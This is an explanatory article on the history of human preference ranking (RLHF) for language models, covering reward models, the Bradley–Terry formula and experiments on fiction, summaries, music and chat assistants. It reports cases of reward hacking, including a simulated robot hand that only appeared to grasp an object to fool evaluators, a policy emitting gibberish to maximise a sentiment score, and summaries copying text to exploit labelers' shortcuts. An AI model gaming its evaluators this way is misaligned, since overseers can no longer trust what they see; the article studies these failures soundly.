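# Human preference ranking of AI-written text: how it worked, why it sufficed for weak models and where it stopped being enough

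## Why people were asked to compare outputs

Human preference ranking is a way of training a language model, a program that writes text, by asking people which of its texts they prefer. A person reads a prompt (the text that goes into the model) and two or more outputs (the texts the model writes in response), then picks the best one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train the model. From about 2019 to 2023, AI developers relied heavily on this method to turn models that had only learned to predict text into systems that could summarize a post, follow an instruction or hold a conversation.

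The technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the method to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011, and the term to papers from 2021 and 2022. The people paid to judge outputs are called labelers. In the first published experiments on fiction, they compared continuations about a sentence long. Labelers compared whole stories and poems later, when people began asking chat assistants for them.

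### What a base model did with a prompt

The starting point was a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. The best-known one in 2019 was GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 8 million web pages. Given a prompt, GPT-2 computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

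GPT-2 continued a prompt rather than responding to it. Given the opening of a news story, it wrote more of the story in roughly the same style. At its best, the output stayed coherent for a page or more, but the model also repeated itself, changed topic without warning, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI found that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do poorly on technical or obscure ones.

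A language model's most probable text is not necessarily its best. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 a prompt about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one overall, produced half a sentence about a study from a Mexican university and then repeated the university's name over and over. When they instead drew each word at random, in proportion to its probability, the text was incoherent, and the unicorns became "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge."

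The loops occur because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another. Human writers keep using words that the model rates as fairly improbable. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck and colleagues (2019) found that when their model always took the most probable next word, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text.

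Better ways of drawing words helped. Holtzman and colleagues proposed drawing only from the smallest set of words that together hold most of the probability, which excludes the many unlikely, bad candidates and avoids most of the looping. But this doesn't change the model's predictions, which are part of the problem. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons. Training on prediction doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate all of its training text, including the bad writing. And a model in use has to continue its own words, which may look unlike the human text it learned from.

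### Why nobody could write the rule down

The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which each finished output receives a number (the reward) and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In chess, the reward can be based on who won, but for a story, someone would have to decide how to calculate it. A program can count spelling mistakes or check that a character from the first paragraph appears again, but a dull story can score higher on such tests than a good one. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* points out that "good" depends on context, since a reader wants creativity from a story and truth from an informative passage. It concludes that writing a formula for such qualities "seems intractable".

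Researchers had scores that measured word overlap. The standard one for summaries is ROUGE (Lin, 2004), a set of measures that count the words and word sequences a machine's summary shares with human-written ones. Overlap can be a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose a person's summary reads "The mayor resigned on Tuesday". The false output "The mayor did not resign on Tuesday" contains four of those five words, while the true output "City leader steps down" contains none.

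ROUGE could rank whole summarization systems fairly reliably when its scores were averaged over many documents. However, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) points out that ROUGE could hardly tell good summaries of the same document from bad ones. Reinforcement learning depends on that distinction because it adjusts the model according to the scores of single outputs.

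Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found that training a model on ROUGE alone raised its score but made its summaries less readable. On news articles, the score rose from 38.30 to 41.16 on the version of ROUGE that counts single words, while human ratings of readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. One summary of a motor-racing report scored 50 despite trailing off into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The summary from the ordinary prediction-trained model scored about 42. Readers gave the highest ratings to summaries from a model trained with both methods, which suggests that ROUGE was useful as part of the training but should not have been maximized alone.

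ROUGE also became less reliable as the summaries improved. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score was the one their labelers preferred. For models trained to imitate human summaries, this happened about 57% of the time. For stronger models trained on human preferences, it happened about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Stories are even harder to evaluate with overlap scores, because an opening can have many good continuations and the human-written reference is only one of them. *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) collected five human ratings for each of 2,000 machine-written stories and compared them with BLEU, which also counts word sequences shared with a human text. The correlation between BLEU and the human ratings was −0.02 for one collection of stories and −0.05 for the other, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0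 is none.

### The loop in four steps

A reader can say which of two stories is better without being able to write either one or state the rule for a good story. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks like this, where people can recognize the behavior they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. When *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a training run used 2 million outputs, too many for any team of labelers to score. So a second model learned to predict the labelers' choices from a few thousand examples and scored the rest.

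The procedure runs as follows.

1. Sample outputs. The researchers take a prompt, such as a passage from a novel, and have the model write several different continuations. Because the software draws words partly at random, the same prompt gives different texts.
2. Collect comparisons. A labeler reads the prompt and the outputs and picks the best. The researchers asked for a choice rather than a mark out of ten because people gave choices more consistently.
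3. Fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number. Training adjusts it until the outputs that labelers chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over.
4. Train the policy. The policy is the model that does the writing, and it begins as a copy of the base model or of a version that has first imitated human examples. It writes an output, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy's probabilities a little toward outputs that score well. This repeats, with no person in the loop, hundreds of thousands of times or more.

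The fourth step needs a brake. The reward model has seen only the sort of text that the earlier model wrote, and its scores for anything very different are guesses. Left alone, the policy can wander into strange text that happens to get a high number. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, a deduction that grows as the policy's outputs become less likely under the model it started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.)

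In one of their settings, the penalty would take about 0.23 off the score of an output that was ten times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. The penalty also discourages the policy from converging on a single output. In the fiction experiments, labelers judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

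Researchers can then return to the first step, sample from the improved policy, and ask people to compare the new outputs. They can use these comparisons to train the reward model on the new kind of text before its predictions based on older text do much harm.

### From choices to scores

Step three hides a small puzzle. Labelers say only "this one", yet the reward model has to produce a number for each output. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. It gives each item a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

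P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two poems on the same subject have scores of 3 and 2, the model predicts that labelers will choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, because the difference is 1 and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. The prediction is 50% for equal scores, 88% for a difference of 2, and 95% for a difference of 3. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A single score therefore means nothing until researchers fix a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

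Training uses the formula in reverse, working from labelers' choices to scores. For each comparison, the reward model's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. If it scored poem A 1 point above poem B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler picks A and 1.31 when the labeler picks B. If 100 labelers vote and 73 choose A, the gap that minimizes the total loss is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. A larger gap would add too much loss on the 27 votes for B, and a smaller one would add too much on the 73 votes for A. In practice most pairs get far fewer votes, so the reward model has to combine what it learns from many pairs, which is how it can score a poem that no labeler has seen.

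The formula makes the substantial assumption that every output sits somewhere on one scale and that disagreement is noise around it. It also implies that labelers almost never err when the gap between two outputs is large enough, but people get tired or click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the prediction for the two poems from 73% to about 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%, however large the gap.

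### Backflips, Atari and a hand that missed

In experiments run jointly by OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of video clips rather than text. Each clip lasted one to two seconds and showed a simulated robot moving or a program playing an Atari game. The contractors could choose one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The learning program's only reward came from a model that was being trained on these answers. The program had no access to the game score or the robot task's built-in reward.

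With 700 comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and gave mixed results. In the racing game *Enduro*, training on human feedback worked better than training on the real score, apparently because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In *Qbert*, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

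In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behavior with no built-in score, and landed upright each time. It learned from about 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand took two hours and produced a much less elegant flip.

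The project also ran into two kinds of failure. The first appeared in a test where the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. Some *Pong* players learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless identical rallies. Here the reward model was at fault, since a person watching would not have approved, and collecting fresh comparisons during training fixed the problem.

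The other failure came from the evaluators. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators approved, and the reward model correctly learned that they approved. More comparisons from the same camera would only have strengthened the behavior. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

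## Choosing the best of four story continuations, 2019–2020

In September 2019, two years after the backflip experiment, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same method to text, training GPT-2 on human choices for four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage of fiction, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The model did well on the fiction tasks with few labels. On the summaries, it learned to copy sentences from the original, which the researchers disliked even though the labelers liked it.

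### What the labelers read

The passages came from BookCorpus, a dataset that consists mostly of novels. Each was 32 to 64 tokens long, or roughly two to four sentences (a token is a word or a fragment of a word). The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest one, and first trained it further on BookCorpus so that its output would read like a novel. The model continued each passage for 24 tokens. Software then cut the continuation at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and discarded it if there was none, so labelers read something close to a complete sentence.

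Labelers saw a passage with four continuations and picked the best one. Showing four options instead of two saves effort because the labeler reads the passage only once to compare them all.

For the happy-tone task, labelers had to choose the most positive continuation, judging by the mood of the characters, the mood of the narrator and what the events implied. They had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. For the description task, they considered how many physical details a continuation contained and how well these conveyed the look, sound or smell of the scene. Abstract facts did not count. The instructions for both tasks left out whether the continuation made sense as the next sentence of the story. Labelers also studied about 50 comparisons that the researchers had answered, so the written instructions did not fully define the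 task.

In one passage, characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying papers. One continuation from the base model began "Hello, can I help you?" The model trained to write happy continuations wrote "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them". In another passage, Ailia wonders whether it is safe to travel and looks behind her. The base model wrote "There were no signs of anyone." The model trained to write descriptive continuations wrote a more vivid sentence, "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight", but nobody called Kaya appears in the passage.

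### Checking labelers without an answer key

The labelers worked through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. On factual tasks, such a company can check its workers by including questions with known answers. There is no known answer to which of four sentences is the happiest, so Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It mixed these benchmark questions with the real ones it sent to freelancers, varying how often they appeared based on its confidence in each worker. It dropped freelancers who did badly on them.

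The benchmark questions all used text from the base model, so at the start of training they looked exactly like the real questions. As the policy changed, its continuations began to look different, and an attentive worker might have noticed which questions were tests. The checks also cost money. Ziegler and colleagues report only the labels they used for training, and in a short training run the benchmark answers and discarded work could easily outnumber those labels.

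An earlier version of the task asked labelers to rate each continuation from 1 to 10. A rating in principle carries more information than a choice, but it made bad work harder to detect. When most scores fell on one or two values, such as 7 and 8, a worker could get past the filter for bad work with a simple strategy. Two careful labelers could also rank the continuations in the same order but use different parts of the scale, so the researchers had to rescale everyone's numbers before comparing them. The scores also drifted during training. Labelers adjusted as the model's writing changed, so a 7 late in the run meant something different from a 7 at the start. A labeler choosing among four continuations on the same screen doesn't need to remember a scale.

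Even so, people often chose differently. To measure this, Scale sent 5% of the questions to five labelers each, and two researchers later answered 100 of them themselves. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. On happy continuations, two labelers agreed 38% of the time, a researcher and a labeler 44%, and two researchers 62%. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 46%, 38% and 61%. The paper's appendix gives these figures, with margins of error of 2 percentage points for pairs of labelers and 5 for the others. The main text conflicts with the appendix, giving the 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labelers.

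The researchers disagreed with each other almost four times in ten, even though they had designed the tasks and were trying to answer carefully. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because the four options often came from the same model and were about equally good. Because careful people disagreed this often, Scale couldn't treat a single odd choice as evidence of careless work.

### Learning from a choice among four

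The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that a person prefers one output to another. Ziegler and colleagues used its natural extension to four outputs. If the reward model gives them scores r0, r1, r2 and r3, the predicted chance that the labeler picks output b is

P(b) = exp(rb) / (exp(r0) + exp(r1) + exp(r2) + exp(r3))

and the loss for that comparison is

loss = −log P(b)

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model scores four continuations at 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The exponentials add up to 5.97, and dividing each one by this total gives the predicted chances.

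| Score | Exponential | Predicted chance of being chosen | Loss if the labeler chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 45.5% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 27.6% | 1.29 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 16.7% | 1.79 |
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 10.2% | 2.29 |

A reward model that scored all four continuations equally would have a loss of 1.39 whichever one the labeler picked. This model has a lower loss if the labeler picks either of the two continuations it scored highest, and a higher loss otherwise.

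Suppose the labeler picks the continuation with a score of 0.5. Training then raises that score and lowers the other three. The upward push is proportional to one minus the choice's predicted chance (1 − 0.276, or 0.724), and each downward push is proportional to that continuation's own predicted chance (0.455, 0.167 or 0.102). The score of the continuation that the reward model had wrongly ranked first therefore falls the most. The labeler's choice shows that the chosen continuation beat each of the other three, but not how those three rank against each other.

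Ziegler and colleagues printed the loss formula without its minus sign. As printed, the formula would make all the losses in the last column negative, and the lowest, −2.29, would be for the continuation to which the model gave the lowest probability of winning. Since training lowers the loss, the reward model would learn to give low scores to whatever people liked. Stiennon and colleagues included the minus sign in the version for pairs that they published a year later, and the 2019 training clearly worked, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

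With only two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, and it makes the same kind of assumption. In the example, the first continuation is 1.65 times as likely to win as the second, whatever the other two are. The assumption can fail if two of the four are nearly identical, because they would split the votes of the people who liked them.

The reward model's input was the passage and the continuation together, up to 88 tokens, and its score was its output at the last token, according to Hugging Face's line-by-line study of the code, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). The researchers trained it on each label only once to keep it from memorizing the small dataset. They then rescaled its scores so that the base model's outputs had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

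They also tried to use a single network as both reward model and policy, hoping that each job would help with the other. They could not get this to work, because they had far less data for the reward model (at most 60,000 labels) than for the policy (2 million outputs).

### Style from people, coherence from the penalty

The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. It trained on

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

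where r is the score, π is the probability that the policy gives to the output, ρ is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a continuation scores 2, the policy has made it 1,000 times as probable as it was at the start, and β is 0.15. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the penalty is 1.04 and the policy receives 0.96. If the policy had made the continuation less probable than before, the logarithm would be negative and the output would earn a small bonus.

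The starting model could already write a plausible next sentence, but it had not been trained to make that sentence cheerful. Labelers could therefore judge style alone, while the penalty for departing from the starting model kept the text coherent.

The best possible policy under this reward shows how that division can work. For any given passage, it is

π(output) ∝ ρ(output) × exp(r/β)

It multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score. With β at 0.15, one extra point of score makes an output almost 800 times as probable. The starting model's probabilities can still outweigh this, because differences between tokens multiply over a sentence. If each of 24 tokens is ten times less probable than the tokens in a normal continuation, the whole text is 10²⁴ times less probable, and it would need about 8 extra points to become equally common.

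The researchers also tried training without the penalty, replacing the labelers with a program they had trained on Amazon product reviews to rate text as positive or negative. The policy learned to respond to very different passages with the same string of words: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The program rated such outputs as 99.97% likely to be positive. When the researchers added a bonus for variety, the policy still produced gibberish.

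In the main fiction experiments, the software adjusted β during training to keep the average of log(π/ρ) near a target, which was 10 for happiness and 6 for description. A value of 10 means that a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, and the factor for description is about 1.3. The trained models still mostly used words that were reasonably probable under the starting model.

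A coding error later flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to get the lowest score. This would usually have led to incoherent text, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing fluently. Because the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it was continuing was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers something like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line.

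### Five thousand choices were enough

Ziegler and colleagues tested the fiction models on 1,024 new passages. For each passage, three labelers saw two continuations from each of two models in random order and picked the best. The majority vote decided the result. After training on 5,000 four-way choices, the happy-tone model beat the base model 88% of the time and the description model beat it 86% of the time. Models trained on 20,000 choices won only 52% and 53% of comparisons with those trained on 5,000. For the happy tone, even 2,500 choices were enough, which suggests that GPT-2 needed little new knowledge for the task.

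Human choices also worked better than an existing automatic measure, the Amazon-review program. Labelers preferred the model trained on their choices to one trained on the program in 77% of cases. The program had learned to recognize the language of satisfied customers, which differs from the language of happy scenes in novels. Given a scene in which Ailia looks up at a man called Gunnar and rises calmly to her feet, the model trained on the program wrote "I love this. I love this whole room," while the model trained on human choices wrote "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back."

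These results have two weaknesses. The labelers who judged the final models came from the same pool as those who supplied the training choices. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", because a model could score well by learning what these labelers choose, even if they choose for bad reasons. They also couldn't say how much the results would vary if they repeated the training, and they thought this variation was the largest source of uncertainty.

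In 2023, Hugging Face rewrote the code for the fiction tasks and obtained learning curves that almost matched those from the original program. Part of OpenAI's data was lost or corrupted, so the team had to substitute similar text. The match is good evidence that others can repeat the training procedure, but it doesn't retest whether readers prefer the results, because software computes the curves.

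### Collecting choices before or during training

The 5,000-choice models used offline collection, meaning that labelers finished before the policy started training and saw only text from the base model. With online collection, labelers keep comparing new outputs while the policy trains, so the reward model can learn about text that the base model would rarely have written.

The researchers collected labels while the policy trained. They set a target for the number of labels at each point and paused training whenever the labelers fell behind. Labelers had to supply three-quarters of the labels planned for the training period by the time the policy had produced half of its 2 million outputs. The software requested labels in advance so that at least 1,000 questions were always waiting, and it retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Answers typically came back in about 30 minutes,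 according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

Online data collection did not help with fiction. Labelers chose the offline and online models equally often for happiness, and chose the online model 52% of the time for description. For summaries, the paper's results table shows that the online model won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, though the introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts. One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that the summarization policy changed far more during training, which made labels on the base model's summaries less useful.

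Online collection was fast, but a fault in any part of the system could stop the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline collection to find it. Quality control was also harder, because by the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers decided that in future they would collect labels in large batches and train between batches, as Stiennon and colleagues did in 2020.

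### The summaries that copied

The news articles came from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and their summaries were based on the highlights published with them. The Reddit posts came from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, in which people had summarized their own posts. Labelers read the original and picked the best of four summaries, each at most 75 tokens. According to their instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense by itself. Labelers had to penalize summaries for including anything that was not in the original, but their instructions did not mention copying.

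After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model wrote summaries that labelers preferred to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. But the researchers found that the model had copied most of its sentences straight from the original text.

The table compares four versions of the model. The copying rates are derived from figures OpenAI published. The researchers themselves judged accuracy on 30 summaries of each kind, counting a summary as accurate if the original text supported everything in it.

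| How the model was trained | Sentences copied whole, Reddit | Sentences copied whole, news | Accurate out of 30, Reddit | Accurate out of 30, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only (base model) | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| Imitating human summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| Imitation, then human choices | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |
| Human choices only | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |

In the human-written summaries, only 1% of sentences for Reddit and 3% for news were copies.

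One Reddit post was a fan's long tribute to the singer Emma Blackery, which the fan summarized as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The model trained only on human choices skipped the opening remark about where the fan had first meant to post the tribute, then copied the next few sentences almost word for word. The model trained by imitation wrote "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why." The fan had actually written about being jealous of Blackery's ability and not being able to explain why her music was so moving.

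The copying involved some selection. The model began its summaries of Reddit posts with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". On news articles, the rate fell from 78% to 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The model may not have learned this from labelers, since the base model also rarely copied such openings.

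Copying is a sensible response to the instructions, because a sentence lifted from the article is usually true, while GPT-2 was bad at paraphrasing and often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. The base model occasionally copied, and labelers looking for accuracy would have chosen those summaries because they were more accurate than the rest. On this account, the labelers did their job, and training made copying more common because it was the safest way to satisfy them.

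That doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copies to summaries written by people. The researchers judged the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They concluded that labelers were saving time with a shortcut, which OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it." Checking for copied text is much faster than checking every claim, and no one had noticed the shortcut because online collection was so rushed. Labelers even preferred a program that returned the first three sentences of the original, choosing it over the trained model 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

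The researchers inferred the shortcut from the labelers' choices, so the evidence for it is indirect. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%), which is consistent with a shortcut that the labelers shared and the researchers did not. But the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be due to chance.

For news articles, the labelers may have had better reasons than the researchers thought. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers more closely and again found that they preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. They examined 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which the labeler strongly favored the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. These summaries had often been written for readers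 who had already seen the headline, which the dataset left out. Stiennon and colleagues judged the labelers' choices reasonable.

Simple copying did poorly with the new labelers on Reddit posts, so the shortcut is a more convincing explanation there. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Stiennon and colleagues had removed posts with very short human-written summaries. Their filter would have excluded the seven-word tribute to Emma Blackery, and a labeler in 2019 could reasonably have preferred almost any other summary to it.

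More labels did not clearly help either. The model trained on 60,000 choices lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60% of comparisons on Reddit posts, and to the one trained on 15,000 in 53% on news. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to noise and thought label quality was the main limit.

Summaries were also harder to judge than fiction. A labeler choosing the happiest sentence looks for one quality, but a labeler choosing a summary may have to weigh one that contains an error against another that misses the main point and a third that repeats itself. Two careful people can notice the same faults and still choose differently. The researchers suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary or correct it, since people who disagree about which fault is worst might agree that each fault is real.

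### One person ranks poems and folk tunes

OpenAI released the code for the fiction tasks, and the independent researcher Gwern Branwen tried to use it for poetry and music. Branwen's account, *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, covers work from November 2019 to January 2020, in which one person made all the choices.

Branwen began with poems from a small GPT-2 already trained on poetry, but gave up after a few rounds because the poems took too long to judge. Most were in a modern style without rhyme or meter, so a reader had to decide whether they made sense, and each failed in a different way. Even a poem that Branwen picked out as good includes the lines "and when the house of cheese turns brown / the house turns red". Seeing what is wrong with them requires knowing about houses and cheese, and Branwen doubted that a reward model could learn this from choices between pairs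 of poems.

Music seemed easier because its most obvious fault was repetition. The model wrote folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents notes as letters. Branwen listened to about ten seconds of each of two tunes and chose the better one. Branwen could manage at most an hour per session, which produced about 200 choices. Over 23 rounds of training and rating, more than 40 hours of listening produced 7,429 choices. The number of pairs was slightly lower, because Branwen recorded each tie as one win for each tune.

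The first obstacle was a rule in OpenAI's code, left over from the fiction tasks, that gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. Tunes in ABC notation rarely contain full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the policy had nothing to learn from. Branwen had overlooked a brief mention of the rule in the paper and took some time to find the cause.

With the rule gone, training runs kept collapsing into tunes that repeated one or two notes for line after line. The KL penalty had seemed to stop the model from trying anything new, so Branwen had weakened it, lowering the initial β from 0.15 to 0.02. With the penalty strengthened again, runs still collapsed, but suddenly and after a long stable period. Branwen explains that once the policy finds any string that the reward model scores highly, it gains little by trying others. Branwen could mark that string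 as a loser and retrain the reward model, but the next run would take a day or more and then collapse into a different string.

For the final test, Branwen stopped a run before it was likely to collapse and did a blind comparison of the trained model's tunes with those of the model before preference training. The trained model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (Branwen gives 46%), so the test shows no improvement. It also does not show that training made the tunes worse, because a result at least this uneven would happen about one time in nine if the two models were equally good.

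Branwen mainly suspected that there were too few choices, since OpenAI had used 60,000 for summaries. The number can't be the whole explanation, because 5,000 had been enough for fiction. The fiction labelers had compared four short continuations of the same passage, so the options differed only in the part they were judging. Branwen compared tunes of up to 256 tokens that had nothing in common, and one might win because of its key, its rhythm or its opening bar. Branwen likened this to running an experiment on random people instead of identical twins, which takes far more subjects to detect the same effect.

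Branwen also regretted choosing the training settings by intuition instead of testing many combinations, since other settings might have produced a better reward model. Another regret was using a script that automatically marked broken or repetitive tunes as losers. The script saved a lot of listening, but it supplied about 18,000 of the 25,500 ratings. As a result, the reward model may have learned mostly to recognize faulty notation, and very little about which of two playable tunes Branwen would prefer.

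## From summaries to chat assistants, 2020–2023

OpenAI's researchers thought poor labels had limited the quality of their 2019 summaries, so they changed how they worked with labelers for the next project. Stiennon and colleagues published the results in September 2020. Over the next three years, researchers on larger projects extended preference ranking from summaries to almost any kind of text a person might request.

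*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of models that carry out written instructions. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Meta gathered the largest collection, more than a million comparisons, for *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

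| Project | Labelers | What they judged | Amount collected | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Freelancers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Two summaries, on a nine-point scale | 64,832 comparisons | 77% between labelers and researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale | Four to nine outputs, ranked from best to worst | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 73% between labelers |
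| Bai and colleagues | Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Two chat replies, with a strength of preference | About 162,000 comparisons | 63% between workers and researchers |
| Touvron and colleagues | Workers from outside vendors | Two chat replies, with four grades of preference | 1,418,091 comparisons | Higher when the replies were clearly different |

### Closer contact with labelers

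After the 2019 models produced copied summaries, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches instead of during training. They sent labelers a large set of comparisons, retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, trained a new policy, and then sent out the next set. They paid labelers by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

New labelers began with paid training on summaries that the researchers had already judged. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a labeler over video. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare people's answers,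 and they dismissed the weakest performers.

The task also changed. Labelers first read each summary without the Reddit post and wrote down what they thought it meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. Then they read the post and compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Their instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: it should capture the essence of the post, be clear, be accurate, serve the same purpose as the post, be short, and match the post's style.

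These qualities could conflict. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 worried that she would cry while trying on wedding dresses in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary covered both the dresses and her trouble with the bridal party but wrongly described her as having doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

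Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in 2020, up from 38% for Reddit summaries in 2019. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because chance alone gives 50% agreement with the two options used in 2020 and only 25% with the four used in 2019. A fairer comparison is with how often the researchers agreed with each other. In 2019 they did so 61% of the time, far more often than the labelers agreed with them. In 2020 they did so 73% of the time, and the difference from the labelers' 77% was within the margin of error. The labelers were by then applying the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers were.

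The 77% figure comes from pairs of summaries written by one of the weaker models; the researchers estimated 73% for the whole training set. Labelers may have found the best model's summaries harder to rank. They agreed with each other on 71% of pairs from a model that had only imitated human summaries, but on 60% of pairs from the model of the same size trained on preferences. The 60% figure has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the drop is only suggestive.

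On pairs that several labelers had judged, taking the majority view of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually paid for only one opinion per pair, because they preferred to cover more pairs. They also tried discarding answers that labelers were unsure of and excluding the labelers who agreed least with the researchers. Neither made the reward model more accurate, which suggests that even uncertain choices contained useful information.

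The researchers first trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate human-written summaries. After preference training, labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model won about 65% of comparisons, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of its summaries. It also copied slightly less from the posts than the imitation model did, so preference training had not led to the copying seen in 2019.

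The comparisons behind this improvement took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the researchers did not spend a similar amount on having people write good summaries for the model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons worked much better than imitating the summaries Reddit users had happened to write, but not how they would have fared against carefully written examples that took as much time to produce.

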